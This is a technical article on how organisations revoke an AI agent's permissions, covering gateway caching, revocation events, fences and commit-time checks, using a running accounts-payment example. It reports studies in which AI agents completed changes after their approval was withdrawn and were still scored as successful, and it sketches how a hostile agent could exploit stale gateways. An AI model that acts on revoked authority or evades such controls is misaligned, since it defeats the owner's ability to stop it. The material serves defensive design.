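Suppose a gateway fetches the revocation list every 10 seconds and may rely on a copy for up to 60 seconds. An outage of less than 50 seconds blocks nothing. When a ten-minute outage begins, the gateway's copy is on average 5 seconds old, so the gateway works for another 55 seconds and then blocks everything for 545. An agent making two legitimate calls a second loses 1,090 of them. Raising the limit to 300 seconds reduces the loss to 610 calls, but it also raises the maximum number of calls the gateway could allow based on an outdated list from 120 to 600.

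A single limit for all actions is therefore hard to justify. A simple model indicates how it should vary. Let a be the age of the gateway's information and λ the rate at which the owner revokes this permission. For small values, the chance that the permission has ended since the last update is about λa. If a forbidden call does harm H and delaying a legitimate call costs b, the gateway should allow calls while:

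```
a < b / (λH)
```

Suppose an owner revokes a permission once in 100 days on average, and a delay costs €1. If a wrong payment would cost €1,000, the gateway may rely on an old answer for up to 2 hours 24 minutes. The limit falls to 8.6 seconds for deleting the only copy of a ledger, where the loss is €1 million, and rises to ten days for saving a draft report, where a mistake costs €10. If the bank can recall a payment, H, the loss from a wrong action, is smaller and the limit is longer.

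These limits are too generous when there is an attacker. Revocations cluster around incidents, and a thief who controls the accounts agent may cut a gateway's connection to keep using a revoked permission. A hostile agent is also likely to make calls faster than an honest one. But if gateways fail closed, anyone who can bring down the decision point can halt all the company's payments, so the decision point needs to be hard to bring down.

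For the most harmful actions, the limit can be zero, so that the gateway makes a live check on every call. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* suggests this for high-impact work. The extra checks may be tolerable, because much of what agents do is reading. In 204 recorded runs of file and database tasks, agents made 3,436 tool calls, of which 921 were accepted calls that changed something. If the gateway had made live checks on only those 921, it could have used cached answers for almost three quarters of the calls. These were benchmark tasks, and an agent whose whole job is to pay invoices would need live checks on a larger share of its calls.

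There is little direct evidence that ranking actions by risk helps. The same study tested a risk-aware schedule on the recorded calls and required a 30% improvement on each of two measures. The schedule met neither requirement, and the results were slightly worse than without it. This does not rule out a benefit from separate limits for payments and reads, but the case for them currently rests on reasoning like the model above.

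### One consistent answer, or copies that lag

A company may run several copies of its decision point so that one failure does not stop everything. But if the manager triggers the stop switch at one copy, another may approve a payment before the change reaches it.

Saha forbids this by requiring the copies to be linearizable, meaning that they behave as if there were only one. Once a change has taken effect, every later decision reflects it, whichever copy makes the decision. The rule covers the stop switch, budgets and approvals, so two copies cannot each approve a €1,000 payment when only €1,000 is left in the budget. Each decision checks the stop switch before anything else, and no policy can override the switch.

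To meet this requirement, the copies have to coordinate before they respond, or send every request through a leader. Coordination adds a network delay to each decision. A copy that loses contact with the others must stop responding, since someone may have triggered the switch elsewhere. Its gateways then have no decision point and, if they fail closed, block every request, so the company avoids a few wrong approvals but has an occasional outage.

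Consistency between the copies also doesn't cover what happens after a decision. A permit issued at 11:59:59 may still reach its gateway after noon. Saha lets the decision point set a deadline, `execute_within`, after which the permit is void. With a 30-second deadline, the gateway could still make that payment at 12:00:28. Each permit covers only one attempt, so the number of late payments depends on how many permits are outstanding at noon, however fast the agent works.

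Zanzibar, the central authorisation system that Google described publicly in 2019, keeps copies of its permission data in many places and timestamps every change. Most checks are fast because they use a slightly old snapshot from a nearby copy. The design focuses on cases where an old snapshot would be particularly harmful.

Google calls this danger the "new enemy" problem. Suppose the manager removes a contractor from a folder at noon, and a colleague adds a confidential contract to it at 12:01. If the system checks the contractor's access against a snapshot from 11:59, the contractor can read a document that did not exist while he had access. A similar leak occurs if the system applies two permission changes in the wrong order. For example, the colleague may move existing files into the folder after the contractor is removed, and the files inherit the folder's permissions. If the system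 processes the move first, the contractor can briefly open them.

Zanzibar prevents this with consistency tokens, which Google calls zookies. Before an application saves new content, it checks permissions against the latest snapshot and receives a token that encodes a time. It stores the token with the content and includes it in later checks, for which Zanzibar uses a snapshot at least as recent as the token. The contract carries a token from 12:01, so no later check on it can use the 11:59 snapshot. Checks on older documents can still use older data, which keeps them fast.

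The tokens protect new content from old permissions, but they are less useful to a manager who wants to stop payments. An invoice registered at 11:30 carries a token from 11:30. At 12:00:03, a check on that invoice is allowed to use a snapshot from 11:59:58, in which the accounts agent still has the right to pay. To prevent this, the gateway would have to request the latest snapshot for every payment or receive a token dated after the right was withdrawn. The second option again requires a message to the gateway.

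### A published maximum

AEGIS's *AIAM-1* (2026), an early draft from a single organisation, requires operators of conforming systems to publish the maximum time between a command to revoke a permission and the moment when no enforcement point accepts it. Operators must also be able to measure this time and show that a revocation has reached every enforcement point. They set the maximum for ordinary revocations themselves, but for an emergency stop it may not exceed 60 seconds.

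At two calls a second, a 60-second limit still allows up to 120 calls. The limit also applies to the whole path, so the 60-second and 30-second caches in the earlier example would together exceed it, although neither does alone. For comparison, OpenAI's *Control Room*, which stops jobs on the company's research infrastructure, halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, reports that OpenAI attributes the delay to a caching layer.

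AEGIS is not entirely consistent on this point. It requires that a revoked permission be unusable for any action not yet committed at the moment of revocation, and it rules out "eventually consistent" revocation. But it also acknowledges that news of a revocation may reach some nodes later than others, so one node may deny an agent while another still permits it. Both statements can hold only if every action gets a live check at its final step, or if "the moment of revocation" means the end of the published delay. An operator should state which it means, because under the second reading 120 more payments could go through before the revocation takes effect.

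A published maximum delay is also of little use unless it covers offline gateways. A disconnected gateway can't receive revocations, so the operator can meet the maximum only if the gateway stops relying on old answers by itself. Racioppi's rule makes it do so in time, provided that the age limit is no longer than the published maximum. With `fail_open`, the maximum would be as long as the longest outage, which nobody can know in advance. AEGIS recommends notifying connected gateways of each revocation rather than relying on them to poll. Notification can make the usual delay much shorter than the maximum.

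## Sending revocations to every gateway

The company can shorten the stale window by notifying the gateways of the withdrawal instead of waiting for their old answers to expire. The standards for doing this come from login systems, where a company wants every application to end an employee's session soon after the login server ends it. They also work for agents, with some additions.

### A revocation as a signed message

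The message is a security event token (SET), a small document, normally digitally signed, that records that something has happened to a user, session or device. It has the same format as many access tokens but does not grant access.

Two specifications from the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for digital identity, build on this format. Tulshibagwale (2025), who co-wrote both, describes them in *SGNL welcomes the publication of the final Shared Signals and CAEP specifications!* Under the Shared Signals Framework (SSF), a transmitter sends events to a receiver. The two agree on which events to exchange, about whom and by which delivery method, and they can test the connection. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines the events. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) lists eight types, including a revoked session, a changed credential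 and a changed claim in a token.

In shortened form, the event for the accounts agent could look like this:

```
{
  "iss": "company-login",
  "jti": "7f31c9",
  "iat": 1791201601,
  "aud": "receiver-1",
  "sub_id": { "format": "opaque",
              "id": "accounts-agent-session-88" },
  "events": {
    "session-revoked": {
      "initiating_entity": "admin",
      "event_timestamp": 1791201600
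    }
  }
}
```

The `jti` field uniquely identifies the event. The manager revoked the session at `event_timestamp`, and the issuer created the message one second later, at `iat`. The event may also include a reason, but only as free text, which a gateway cannot reliably turn into a refusal code.

The event ends a session, but the manager withdrew a delegation. None of the eight types covers the withdrawal of M → A, so the company has to write software that translates between the two, as *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* did for its experiments. It also has to work out which other agents lose the permission and send an event for each, because an event about the accounts agent does not extend to the delegations below it. Ending the session may also remove too much access, if the agent should still be able to read invoices. An event for a changed claim could remove only the right to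 pay, if the agent's token lists that right as a claim.

The format is better suited to emergencies. If an attacker has taken over a whole organisation, a single event with that organisation as its subject can end all the organisation's sessions. Tulshibagwale confirmed this in February 2026, according to the OpenID Shared Signals Working Group's minutes, *WG Meeting* (2026).

### Four steps to a gateway

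Suppose the company runs two receivers. Receiver 1 serves gateways 1 to 4 and receiver 2 serves gateways 5 to 8. The withdrawal then goes through these steps:

1. The issuer records the revocation and stops renewing the agent's tokens.
2. The transmitter, usually part of the same server, puts an event for each receiver into a queue on disk, so that a restart does not lose it.
3. Each receiver verifies its event, stores it and acknowledges it.
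4. Each receiver forwards the event to its four gateways, which verify it, save the denial and discard any cached permits that relied on the old permission.

In step 4, the gateway should write the denial to disk before it confirms anything. If it holds the denial only in memory, it could accept the old token again after a restart at 12:02.

The gateway also needs to check the issuer's signature itself, because the encrypted connection in step 3 authenticates the transmitter only to the receiver, not to gateways further along. *Push-Based Security Event Token (SET) Delivery Using HTTP* (Backman, Jones and colleagues, 2020) therefore recommends signing events that other systems will have to verify later.

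Parecki's *Global Token Revocation* covers the stage before these steps, when the security tool sends its request to the issuer. The draft distinguishes accepting the request from completing it, and the issuer may send a second notice when it has finished. But according to *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, "finished" means that the issuer has revoked its own tokens and requires a new login. The notice includes no confirmation from the gateways.

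Unlike a request of that kind, a SET reports an event without instructing the receiver to act. Backman and colleagues point out that receivers are free to ignore events that do not interest them. The company can configure its own receivers to act on every revocation, but it needs a contract to make the outside payment firm do the same.

### Push and poll

With push delivery, the transmitter sends each event to the receiver's web address. The receiver checks that it can read the event, that the event is authentic and addressed to it, and that it accepts events from this issuer and this transmitter. After storing the event, the receiver should reply at once with the HTTP status code 202, "Accepted", before any further processing. The transmitter therefore does not have to wait for that processing, but a 202 confirms only step 3, not step 4.

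If no reply arrives, the transmitter cannot tell whether the event or the reply was lost. Backman and colleagues leave the response to the implementer, who may resend the event, assume it succeeded or set it aside for a person to examine. For a revocation, resending is the best choice because a duplicate does no harm. Resending helps little if the receiver rejected the event as malformed, because the same event will fail again.

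With poll delivery, the receiver requests events from the transmitter. *Poll-Based Security Event Token (SET) Delivery Using HTTP* (Backman, Jones and colleagues, 2020) allows two forms. In short polling, the transmitter replies immediately, even if it has nothing to send. In long polling, it holds the request open until an event arrives or the request times out. Long polling can be nearly as fast as push, and it suits a receiver whose firewall allows outgoing connections but blocks incoming ones. But the transmitter has to keep a connection open for every receiver.

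The receiver acknowledges events by listing their identifiers in a later request, and the transmitter may then delete those events. It may also delete events that have gone uncollected for too long. A receiver that has been offline for a week could therefore reconnect, get an empty list and appear up to date.

The events alone cannot fill this gap, because each one reports only a change, not the full current state. According to the OpenID Shared Signals Working Group, receivers have no way to request the current status of a user or device. A member proposed adding one in February 2026, using device compliance as the example. Until something similar exists for revocations, the company needs its own rule that a gateway returning from an outage must fetch the complete current state before it accepts calls.

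An hour without events is also ambiguous, because it may mean that nobody revoked anything or that the stream has failed. SSF provides a test event to check the stream, and a February draft of the interoperability profile from the OpenID Foundation (2026) requires transmitters to send one whenever an authorised receiver requests it. A receiver could request one every 10 seconds and treat its information as fresh only while the tests succeed. The test covers only the path to the receiver, so each receiver would have to run a similar test with its gateways.

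Both delivery methods have been IETF Proposed Standards since November 2020. The OpenID Foundation approved SSF 1.0, CAEP 1.0 and a companion specification on account risk on 2 September 2025, according to its *Shared Signals Working Group* page. They are Final Specifications, which the Foundation does not revise.

The interoperability profile, which sets out what products must support to work together, is less settled. The OpenID Foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026) opened the review on 27 July, but on 15 September the working group agreed to revise the profile and then hold a new 15-day review followed by a 60-day one. Software support is also at an early stage. The SSF transmitter in Keycloak, a widely used open-source login server, is still experimental in version 26.7.

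### When an old message arrives late

Suppose the manager suspends the right to pay at 11:50, restores it at 11:55 and revokes it at 12:00. The 11:55 message to gateway 7 goes missing, and a retry delivers it at 12:00:03, two seconds after the revocation arrives. If the gateway acts on whichever message arrived last, it will start allowing payments again.

The delivery standards allow a push transmitter to send the same event several times and a poll transmitter to choose which waiting events to return first.

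The usual remedy is for the issuer to give each change to a permission a sequence number, so that the suspension is 1, the restoration 2 and the revocation 3. A gateway that holds number 3 ignores number 2 if it arrives later. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* includes a sequence number in every revocation and has gateways reject any state with a lower number than the one they hold.

Timestamps are a weaker substitute for sequence numbers. In CAEP the event time is optional, and Cappalli and Tulshibagwale's examples give it in whole seconds, so two changes within a second can have the same time. If two servers issue events, their clocks may also disagree. The examples contain a unique identifier and a transaction number, but neither shows which of two events is newer, so the company would have to add a sequence number itself.

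A second number counts all events on the stream and helps gateways find missing messages. A gateway that has received events 107 and 109 can request 108. But it cannot detect that the most recent event is missing, so the transmitter should regularly announce the latest number.

The counters must survive a crash. If staff restore the issuer from a backup and its counter falls from 90 to 70, gateways will reject the next 20 revocations as old. One remedy is a restore count that increases with each restore and takes precedence over the sequence number.

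The company can avoid most of this by never restoring a revoked permission. If the manager changes their mind, the issuer creates a new permission with a new identifier. Each gateway then only adds to its set of revoked identifiers, so the order of the messages no longer matters. A gateway can still delete an identifier once the permission would have expired. This also fits Pidlisnyi's rule against authority coming back silently.

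### What push changes

Let d be the time a pushed revocation takes to reach a gateway, p the probability that it does not arrive, and T the lifetime of the cached answer on which the gateway otherwise relies. If the message arrives, the stale window lasts d. If it does not, the gateway continues until its old answer expires, which takes T/2 on average. Hence:

```
mean stale window ≈ (1 − p)d + pT/2
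```

With a push delay of 1 second, a loss rate of 1% and a lifetime of 300 seconds, a revoked authorisation keeps working for a mean of 0.99 + 1.5, or about 2.5 seconds. Without push, the mean would be 150 seconds. An agent making two calls a second gets about five stale calls through on average instead of 300.

The worst case is still 300 seconds, or 600 calls. *VERA* suggests allowing for slightly more by multiplying the call rate by the sum of the lifetime and the propagation delay, which gives 602 calls here. The extra second covers a gateway that renewed its old answer before the change reached it.

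More than half of the 2.5-second mean comes from the 1% of messages that go missing. Making delivery ten times faster would reduce the mean to 1.6 seconds, but making losses ten times rarer would reduce it to 1.15. A company that already delivers most revocations within a second should therefore reduce losses before speeding up delivery.

Fleet size matters even more. If losses are independent, at least one of eight gateways misses a revocation 7.7% of the time, and the average wait until the last gateway enforces it is about 13 seconds. With 1,000 gateways, an average of ten miss each revocation, and the wait for the last one is about 270 seconds. An agent that tries one gateway after another can find one that missed the revocation, so push alone gives a large fleet little protection against such an agent.

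Real losses are not independent either. If receiver 2 fails, gateways 5 to 8 all miss the message. An attacker who can block the path to one gateway makes p equal to 1 for that gateway, and the stale window there may last the full T. Lengthening T because push usually works would therefore be a mistake. A lifetime of one hour raises the mean to only 19 seconds but gives that attacker up to an hour.

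### Lists, filters, logs and gossip

The issuer can publish the status of all its tokens instead of sending an event for each revocation. *Token Status List (TSL)* (Looker, Bastian and Bormann, 2026) defines a format for this. The IETF has approved the specification and is preparing it for publication. The issuer gives each token a position in a list of bits. To check a token, the gateway downloads the compressed, signed list and looks up the bit at that position. With two bits per token, the list can also mark a token as suspended.

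One download covers every token on the list, whereas introspection needs a request for each. The issuer also does not learn which token the gateway is checking. But a list of a million tokens takes up 125,000 bytes before compression. If 1% of the tokens, scattered at random, are revoked, no compression method can be expected to shrink the list much below 10,000 bytes. With 1,000 gateways downloading the uncompressed list every 10 seconds, the issuer would have to serve 12.5 megabytes a second.

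A longer interval reduces traffic but allows more stale calls. An example in Looker and colleagues' draft lets gateways cache the list for 12 hours. With that setting, the accounts agent might keep paying invoices until midnight, if its token lasted that long. Because the list is signed, any web server can host it. A careless or hostile host could supply an old copy, so a gateway should reject any list older than the one it has.

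CRLite, a 2017 design for sending all website certificate revocations to browsers, compresses the data with Bloom filters. A Bloom filter is a compact table that flags every revoked item but also some valid ones by mistake. For the company, each mistake would block a legitimate payment. CRLite removes these mistakes by adding a second filter containing the valid items that the first one flagged, a third that corrects the second, and so on until no errors are left. This works only if the issuer knows all valid items when it builds the filters. Tokens issued afterwards need separate treatment until the next build, so the design suits certificates that last for weeks better than ten-minute agent tokens.

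With a revocation log, the issuer adds each revocation to a numbered, signed record, and a gateway reads every entry after the last number it holds. The traffic then depends on the number of new revocations, regardless of how many tokens exist. A gateway that was offline for a week can catch up by reading the entries it missed, if the issuer has kept them.

*Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* reports that Nelson's *Delegation Receipt Protocol* (2026), an individual Internet-Draft, treats such a log as the authoritative source and recommends that independent parties monitor it. A dishonest operator could still show different gateways different versions of the log. In a prototype test, observers who had received different versions detected this only after comparing signed summaries of the log.

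Gateways can also pass revocations to one another, a method called gossip. If every gateway that has a revocation sends it to one random gateway per round, the number of gateways that have it roughly doubles each round at first. The revocation takes about log₂n + ln n rounds to reach all n gateways, or 17 rounds for 1,000 gateways and five for eight. In the later rounds, most of the messages go to gateways that already have the revocation.

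Gossip can work around a broken route from the issuer, but it requires connections between gateways that a company may have separated on purpose. The issuer's signature prevents a hijacked gateway from forging a revocation, but the gateway can still withhold a genuine one.

### Ten mechanisms under the same conditions

Study E-B17 in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, the simulation behind the earlier comparison of polling and push, tested ten mechanisms. The researchers blocked the operator's route to some of the 1,000 gateways but left an independent repair route open. They set the pass marks in advance. A mechanism had to deliver an explicit revocation to every gateway, let few stale calls through, avoid blocking legitimate calls, produce evidence that others could check, and stay within limits on messages and bytes.

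With 20% of the gateways blocked, the mechanisms did as follows:

| Modelled mechanism | Result |
|---|---|
| Push, with repair by other gateways and a readable log | Passed |
| Log polling, two policies | Both passed |
| Push with retries after 1, 2 and 4 seconds and a status check | Reached 80%; no audit evidence |
| CAEP events over an SSF stream | Reached 80%; no audit evidence |
| Status list, polled every 10 seconds | Reached 80%; no audit evidence; 750,000 bytes per gateway |
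| Heartbeats with gossip | No explicit revocation or audit evidence; 12 messages per gateway |
| Credentials that expire after 60 seconds | No explicit revocation or audit evidence |
| Live check on every call, fail open | No explicit revocation or audit evidence; 600 messages per gateway |
| Live check on every call, fail closed | As above, and 20% loss of availability |

The two log-polling policies behaved identically once the researchers gave all mechanisms the same resources, so the table has only nine different designs.

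The unrounded results were 0.877 stale calls and 8.001 messages per gateway for push with repair, and 50.549 and 6.001 for log polling. The live checks used 600 messages per gateway under limits set for 60 seconds, which suggests about ten calls a second. At that rate, polling every 10 seconds leaves an average stale window of 5 seconds, or about 50 calls, which is close to the polling result. The same calculation gives a window of less than a tenth of a second for push with repair.

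With half of the gateways blocked, push with repair still admitted only 1.663 stale calls per gateway, but it needed 9.501 messages, which exceeded the preset cap of 8.1. Log polling stayed at 50.549 stale calls and 6.001 messages. Push with repair needed about five more messages for each additional blocked gateway. If that relationship is linear, which can't be proved from two points, it exceeds the cap when about 22% of gateways are blocked, so it was only just under the cap at 20%.

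The cap matters less to the finance manager. At 9.5 messages per gateway, eight gateways exchange 76 messages, which is negligible compared with the harm from a single wrong payment. An operator with many thousands of gateways and frequent revocations might reasonably prefer the log.

All ten entries are behavioural models, not products, and the study did not test whether any product conforms to a standard. The results depend on which routes the researchers chose to block. Retries would correct most random losses, but they did not help the 20% of gateways that missed the event, presumably because each retry used the same blocked route. The status list seems to have used that route too. An issuer that put the signed list on an independent server might reach every gateway. Several mechanisms also failed because they lacked audit evidence, so a failure in the table does not necessarily mean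 that a mechanism was slow.

### Repairing a missed delivery

A revocation can also fail to reach a gateway after the receiver has acknowledged it. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* tested this with a real Keycloak server in study E-B22. A logout in Keycloak produced a signed CAEP event, which the server pushed to two receivers, each with one gateway. In normal operation, both gateways denied all 225 test calls. The researchers then made receiver B acknowledge the event with a 202 but withhold it from its gateway. Gateway A denied all 225 calls and gateway B allowed all 225, while Keycloak recorded the event as delivered.

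Keycloak was following the standard, since the receiver had acknowledged the event. A larger experiment on 16 machines produced the same kind of failure when a network fault separated a receiver from its gateways.

Study E-B23 shows that polling works as a delivery method in its own right. Receiver A used push and receiver B used polling. Before B polled, its gateway still allowed calls. The first poll returned the event, after which both gateways denied all 225 calls. B acknowledged the event in a second poll, which returned nothing new.

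But polling would not have recovered the pushed event in E-B22, because Keycloak had received a 202 for it and no longer counted it as pending. A second delivery method does not help if the transmitter removes the event from both methods as soon as a receiver acknowledges it.

A repair process therefore has to watch for missing confirmations from the gateways. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* describes three ways to build one:

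- Each gateway sends a signed confirmation once it has installed the denial, and a missing confirmation triggers another delivery.
- Gateways can read the revocation from an independent source, such as a log, whatever the transmitter believes it has delivered.
- The transmitter keeps the event pending until the gateways have enforced it.

The third option conflicts with the advice to acknowledge an event before processing it. The company could keep the quick 202 and add a separate confirmation from the gateways. It could also make each gateway its own receiver, which removes the step between the two machines but requires eight streams instead of two. Even then, the 202 may arrive before the gateway has installed the denial.

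Suppose the company notices a missing confirmation and delivers the revocation by another route within 5 seconds, and that this second route fails 1% of the time. If q is that failure rate and c the repair time, the mean becomes:

```
(1 − p)d + p(1 − q)c + pqT/2
```

With the earlier numbers this is about 1.05 seconds, down from 2.5. Of 1,000 gateways, the average number that keep using old answers until they expire falls from ten to 0.1. That holds only if the two routes fail independently, so a repair service on the same network as the transmitter would help much less.

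The company also needs a complete list of its gateways, because nobody will notice a missing confirmation from an unlisted one. If a listed gateway is unreachable by every route, no protocol can deliver the revocation to it. The company then has to wait for the gateway's old answers to expire, or have the payment tool reject whatever that gateway forwards.

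## Work already queued or under way when permission ends

Even if all eight gateways start refusing the accounts agent within seconds of noon, payments can still go out half a minute later. These payments passed a gateway before the permission was withdrawn and are waiting at a later stage, where nothing checks the permission again.

### A payment that goes out after the shutdown

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* describes a shutdown in which every sign of success is true and the agent's work still takes effect afterwards. The preprint leaves that effect abstract. Applied to the company, the case runs like this:

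- 11:59:58: a gateway permits the payment of a €900 invoice. The payment tool reserves the money at the bank and puts a message in a queue that takes about 40 seconds to clear.
- 12:00:00: the manager withdraws the accounts agent's right to pay.
- 12:00:01: the payment tool acknowledges a request to cancel the task.
- 12:00:02: the issuer revokes the agent's token.
- 12:00:03: the agent's process exits.
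- 12:00:38: a worker program at the payment service takes the message from the queue and turns the reservation into a payment.

The message and the reservation contain everything the worker needs, so it can run without the token or the agent's process. At one payment every two seconds, about 20 are in the queue at noon, and all of them go out.

A queue is only one of the places where such work can survive:

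| What is left over | How it can act after noon | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Queued message | A worker program picks it up | A check when the worker tries to pay |
| Scheduled job | A timer starts it | Disabling the timer and rejecting jobs it has already started |
| Callback | An outside service reports that a step is finished, and the payment resumes | A check when the call arrives |
| Reservation | A later step turns the reserved money into a payment | A check at that step |
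| Derived credential | A token that the agent obtained with its own remains valid | Revoking that token too, or rejecting it at the payment service |

### What cancelling a task achieves

Two widely used protocols let one program cancel a task that another is carrying out. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools, and Agent2Agent (A2A) connects agents to one another. According to the same preprint, cancellation is cooperative in both. In MCP's draft extension for long-running tasks, cancelling changes the task's state eventually, and A2A specifies only an attempt to cancel. This is reasonable because remote work may already be impossible to stop, but the acknowledgement at 12:00:01 is therefore no evidence that the payment has stopped.

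The same weakness exists inside a single program. In the preprint *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six agent-building frameworks by running small workflows without a model, stopping them and recording when their effects occurred. In all five Python frameworks, a tool running on a separate thread completed its action after the caller had seen the run as cancelled. When Khan wrote the tool as an interruptible coroutine instead, the three Python frameworks tested that way cancelled it cleanly. In the JavaScript framework, even asynchronous code kept running. Whether a stop works can therefore depend on a programming detail that the person stopping the run cannot see.

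Time limits had similar gaps. In three of the six frameworks, an action could take effect after the program had reported a timeout. A fourth, CrewAI, reported the timeout only after the action had finished. OpenAI's Agents SDK avoids the problem by not allowing time limits on tools it cannot interrupt.

Pausing for approval was no safer. Five of the frameworks can ask a person to approve an action first, but in all five a parallel action in the same step went ahead during the pause, so the person could reject something that had already happened. Khan then had live models drive unmodified frameworks, and 215 of 1,200 runs leaked in this way. Khan wrote those tasks to provoke the problem, but on more natural customer-service tasks the models made changes one at a time, which does not trigger it.

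Switching to a sturdier workflow engine only partly helps. Khan also tested Temporal, which records completed steps so that a restart does not repeat them. Temporal prevented repeated effects, but a blocking step that sent no progress signals still took effect after its caller had seen the cancellation. The same step stopped properly when it sent progress signals.

Khan's remedy is a gate outside the framework that every effect must pass through. The gate blocks further effects from a cancelled run and adds about a millisecond to each write. It cannot stop effects that have already passed it, so the €900 message, which was queued before the cancellation, would need another check after the gate.

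### Checking when the payment commits

Zheng and Yang (2026), in *CONTINUITY*, separate three events: a model proposes an action, a control admits it, and a service commits it in the outside world. The company's gateways check permission at admission. This makes little difference if the payment commits immediately, but here the payment waits in a queue, so the permission check is 40 seconds old when the money moves.

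With a check at commitment, the payment service verifies the permission and makes the payment in one indivisible step. If these were separate steps, the manager could withdraw the permission after the check but before the payment. A check at the gateway can still refuse hopeless requests early, but its result is provisional.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, a preprint, calls this commit-time authorisation. At the moment of commitment, these conditions must hold:

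- The approval is still live and covers exactly this effect.
- The facts behind it, such as the version of the invoice, have not changed.
- Any earlier steps it depends on are complete.
- The request matches the approved one in target, operation and content.
- Nobody has cancelled the branch of work that the request came from.

A single approval must meet every condition that applies. Suppose the manager gives approval 3 for version 7 of an invoice. The supplier then issues version 8, and the manager gives approval 4 for it but later revokes that approval. A program that checks each condition separately finds a live approval (number 3) and an approval for the current version (number 4), so it pays, even though there is no live approval for version 8. Santos-Grueiro therefore requires every piece of evidence to identify the approval it belongs to.

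Many services check that a record is still at the expected version before they change it. This check does not catch a revocation, because revoking permission to pay an invoice, for example, does not change the invoice record.

Santos-Grueiro also measured what agents do when their authority changes partway through a task. Their instructions were to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. The owner then withdrew the approval or altered something it depended on. The table shows how often each model completed the task without authority on services that had no check at commitment.

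| Model | No signal | Notice of the change |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 |

Fable's totals are lower because its provider refused some of the requests. Notifying the agent helps, but the notice can come too late. In 12 of Qwen's 15 failures, the model had sent the change together with the preparatory step, before any notice could reach it. Giving the agents a tool to look up the current status was less reliable than notifying them. GPT's failures fell to 2, but Sonnet's fell only to 22.

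Ordinary measures of success do not reveal the problem. On three tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service work, Santos-Grueiro revoked permission just before the agent's first change. In 13 of 15 runs the agent made the change anyway, and the benchmark's scorer gave full credit each time.

Services that checked permission at commitment applied no unauthorised changes in these studies. This result was guaranteed because the service and the scoring used the same rule. The time the check took is more informative, averaging less than a millisecond on a complete path of 47 to 57 milliseconds.

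The check is harder when one service holds the approvals and another makes the payments, because no single step covers both. Santos-Grueiro's solution is a reservation of authority, a single-use approval that the approval service issues for one exact payment and the payment service uses up in the step that pays. Once issued, the reservation remains valid until it expires, even if the manager withdraws the original approval. With a lifetime of 30 seconds and clocks accurate to 10 milliseconds, the payment can come at most 30.02 seconds after the approval service issued the reservation. For immediate revocation, the company needs reservations that the approval service can cancel, or a protocol that makes both services commit together.

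### Fences

A fence is a simpler check that can invalidate many permissions at once. The company numbers each generation of the accounts agent's authority, and every payment carries the number under which a gateway permitted it. Suppose that number is 7. When the manager withdraws the authority, the payment service stores 8 as the minimum number it will accept for that agent. It then rejects every payment numbered 7, no matter when the payment entered the queue.

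If the fence takes effect at 12:00:08, about four of the 20 queued payments have already gone out, and the service rejects the rest. The loss now depends on how long the fence takes to install. A longer queue no longer adds to the loss and even reduces it, because fewer payments reach the end of the queue before the fence is in place.

The fence has to be at the last point where the payment can still be refused. If the bank turns reservations into payments without checking with the payment service again, that point is the bank. The fence also has to be saved on disk, like a denial at a gateway, so that it survives a restart.

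### Permits with a deadline

The company can also limit late payments without a fence by using the `execute_within` deadline in Saha's draft protocol. If the gateway finds at the moment of execution that the permit has expired or been revoked, it does not act and reports the outcome as "not_attempted".

The deadline binds only the gateway, and the protocol passes nothing on to the systems behind the gateway. A gateway that hands over a payment one second before the deadline has complied, even if the payment then waits in a queue for 40 seconds. To stop such a late payment, the payment tool would have to copy the deadline into the queued message, and the payment service would have to enforce it.

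A different problem arises if a gateway crashes after sending a payment but before recording the result, because its records then do not show whether the money moved. Saha forbids the gateway to send the payment again unless it can establish that the first attempt had no effect. Otherwise it must report a "timeout", meaning an unknown result, and leave the matter to the bank or a member of staff. The payment tool can reduce the risk of paying twice by deriving a reference number from the permit and giving it to the bank, so that the bank treats a repeat as the same payment.

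The deadline also limits how long an unused permit ties up part of a budget. If no report has arrived by then, the decision point releases the reserved money and records the release. But if a gateway paid €900 and crashed before reporting it, the release would leave the budget €900 too high, and the agent could spend that amount again.

### Closing every route for the old authority

A fence protects only one service, but the accounts agent may have left work at the payment service, the bank and the outside payment firm, with messages in transit between them. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* describes a protocol for reaching "root-scoped quiescence", a state in which a particular source of authority can no longer cause any new effect at the services the protocol covers.

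The preprint calls such a source a root. The manager's grant to the accounts agent and the grant to the purchasing agent have to count as separate roots, or retiring one would retire the other.

The company's permissions ledger first retires number 7 for the accounts grant in a single durable step. After that, no one can issue or extend authority under that number. The same step fixes the list of services that the old authority could reach and the list of messages already in transit between them. Retiring the number does not stop the queued payments, so each listed service then installs its own fence.

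Every service sorts the old payments by their place in its own log, so nobody has to compare clocks on different machines. The service treats payments before the fence as accepted and issues a signed receipt for each once the fence is in place. It rejects any that come after. The four payments that went out between noon and 12:00:08 therefore get receipts, although they committed after the manager withdrew the authority. Quiescence means the company can account for those payments and no more will follow.

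Two services can each correctly report no outstanding work while a live job is in transit between them. Suppose the payment service sends a job to the outside firm, then checks its records and finds nothing outstanding. The firm checks its own records just before the job arrives and also finds nothing. The protocol therefore gives each message a unique identifier and requires exactly one final outcome for it: the receiver accepted it, a fence rejected it, or it expired under an enforced deadline. Counting messages would not be enough, because one lost message and one duplicate would cancel out.

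The company's software combines the reports into one of three verdicts:

- **Quiescent:** every service has its fence, every old payment has a receipt or another final outcome, and so does every message.
- **Not quiescent:** the evidence shows something still live, such as an open reservation.
- **Indeterminate:** nobody has found live work, but some evidence is missing or contradictory.

If the firm is offline and the bank reports an open reservation, the verdict is "not quiescent", because a known problem takes priority over missing information. Waiting longer never changes either negative verdict to "quiescent".

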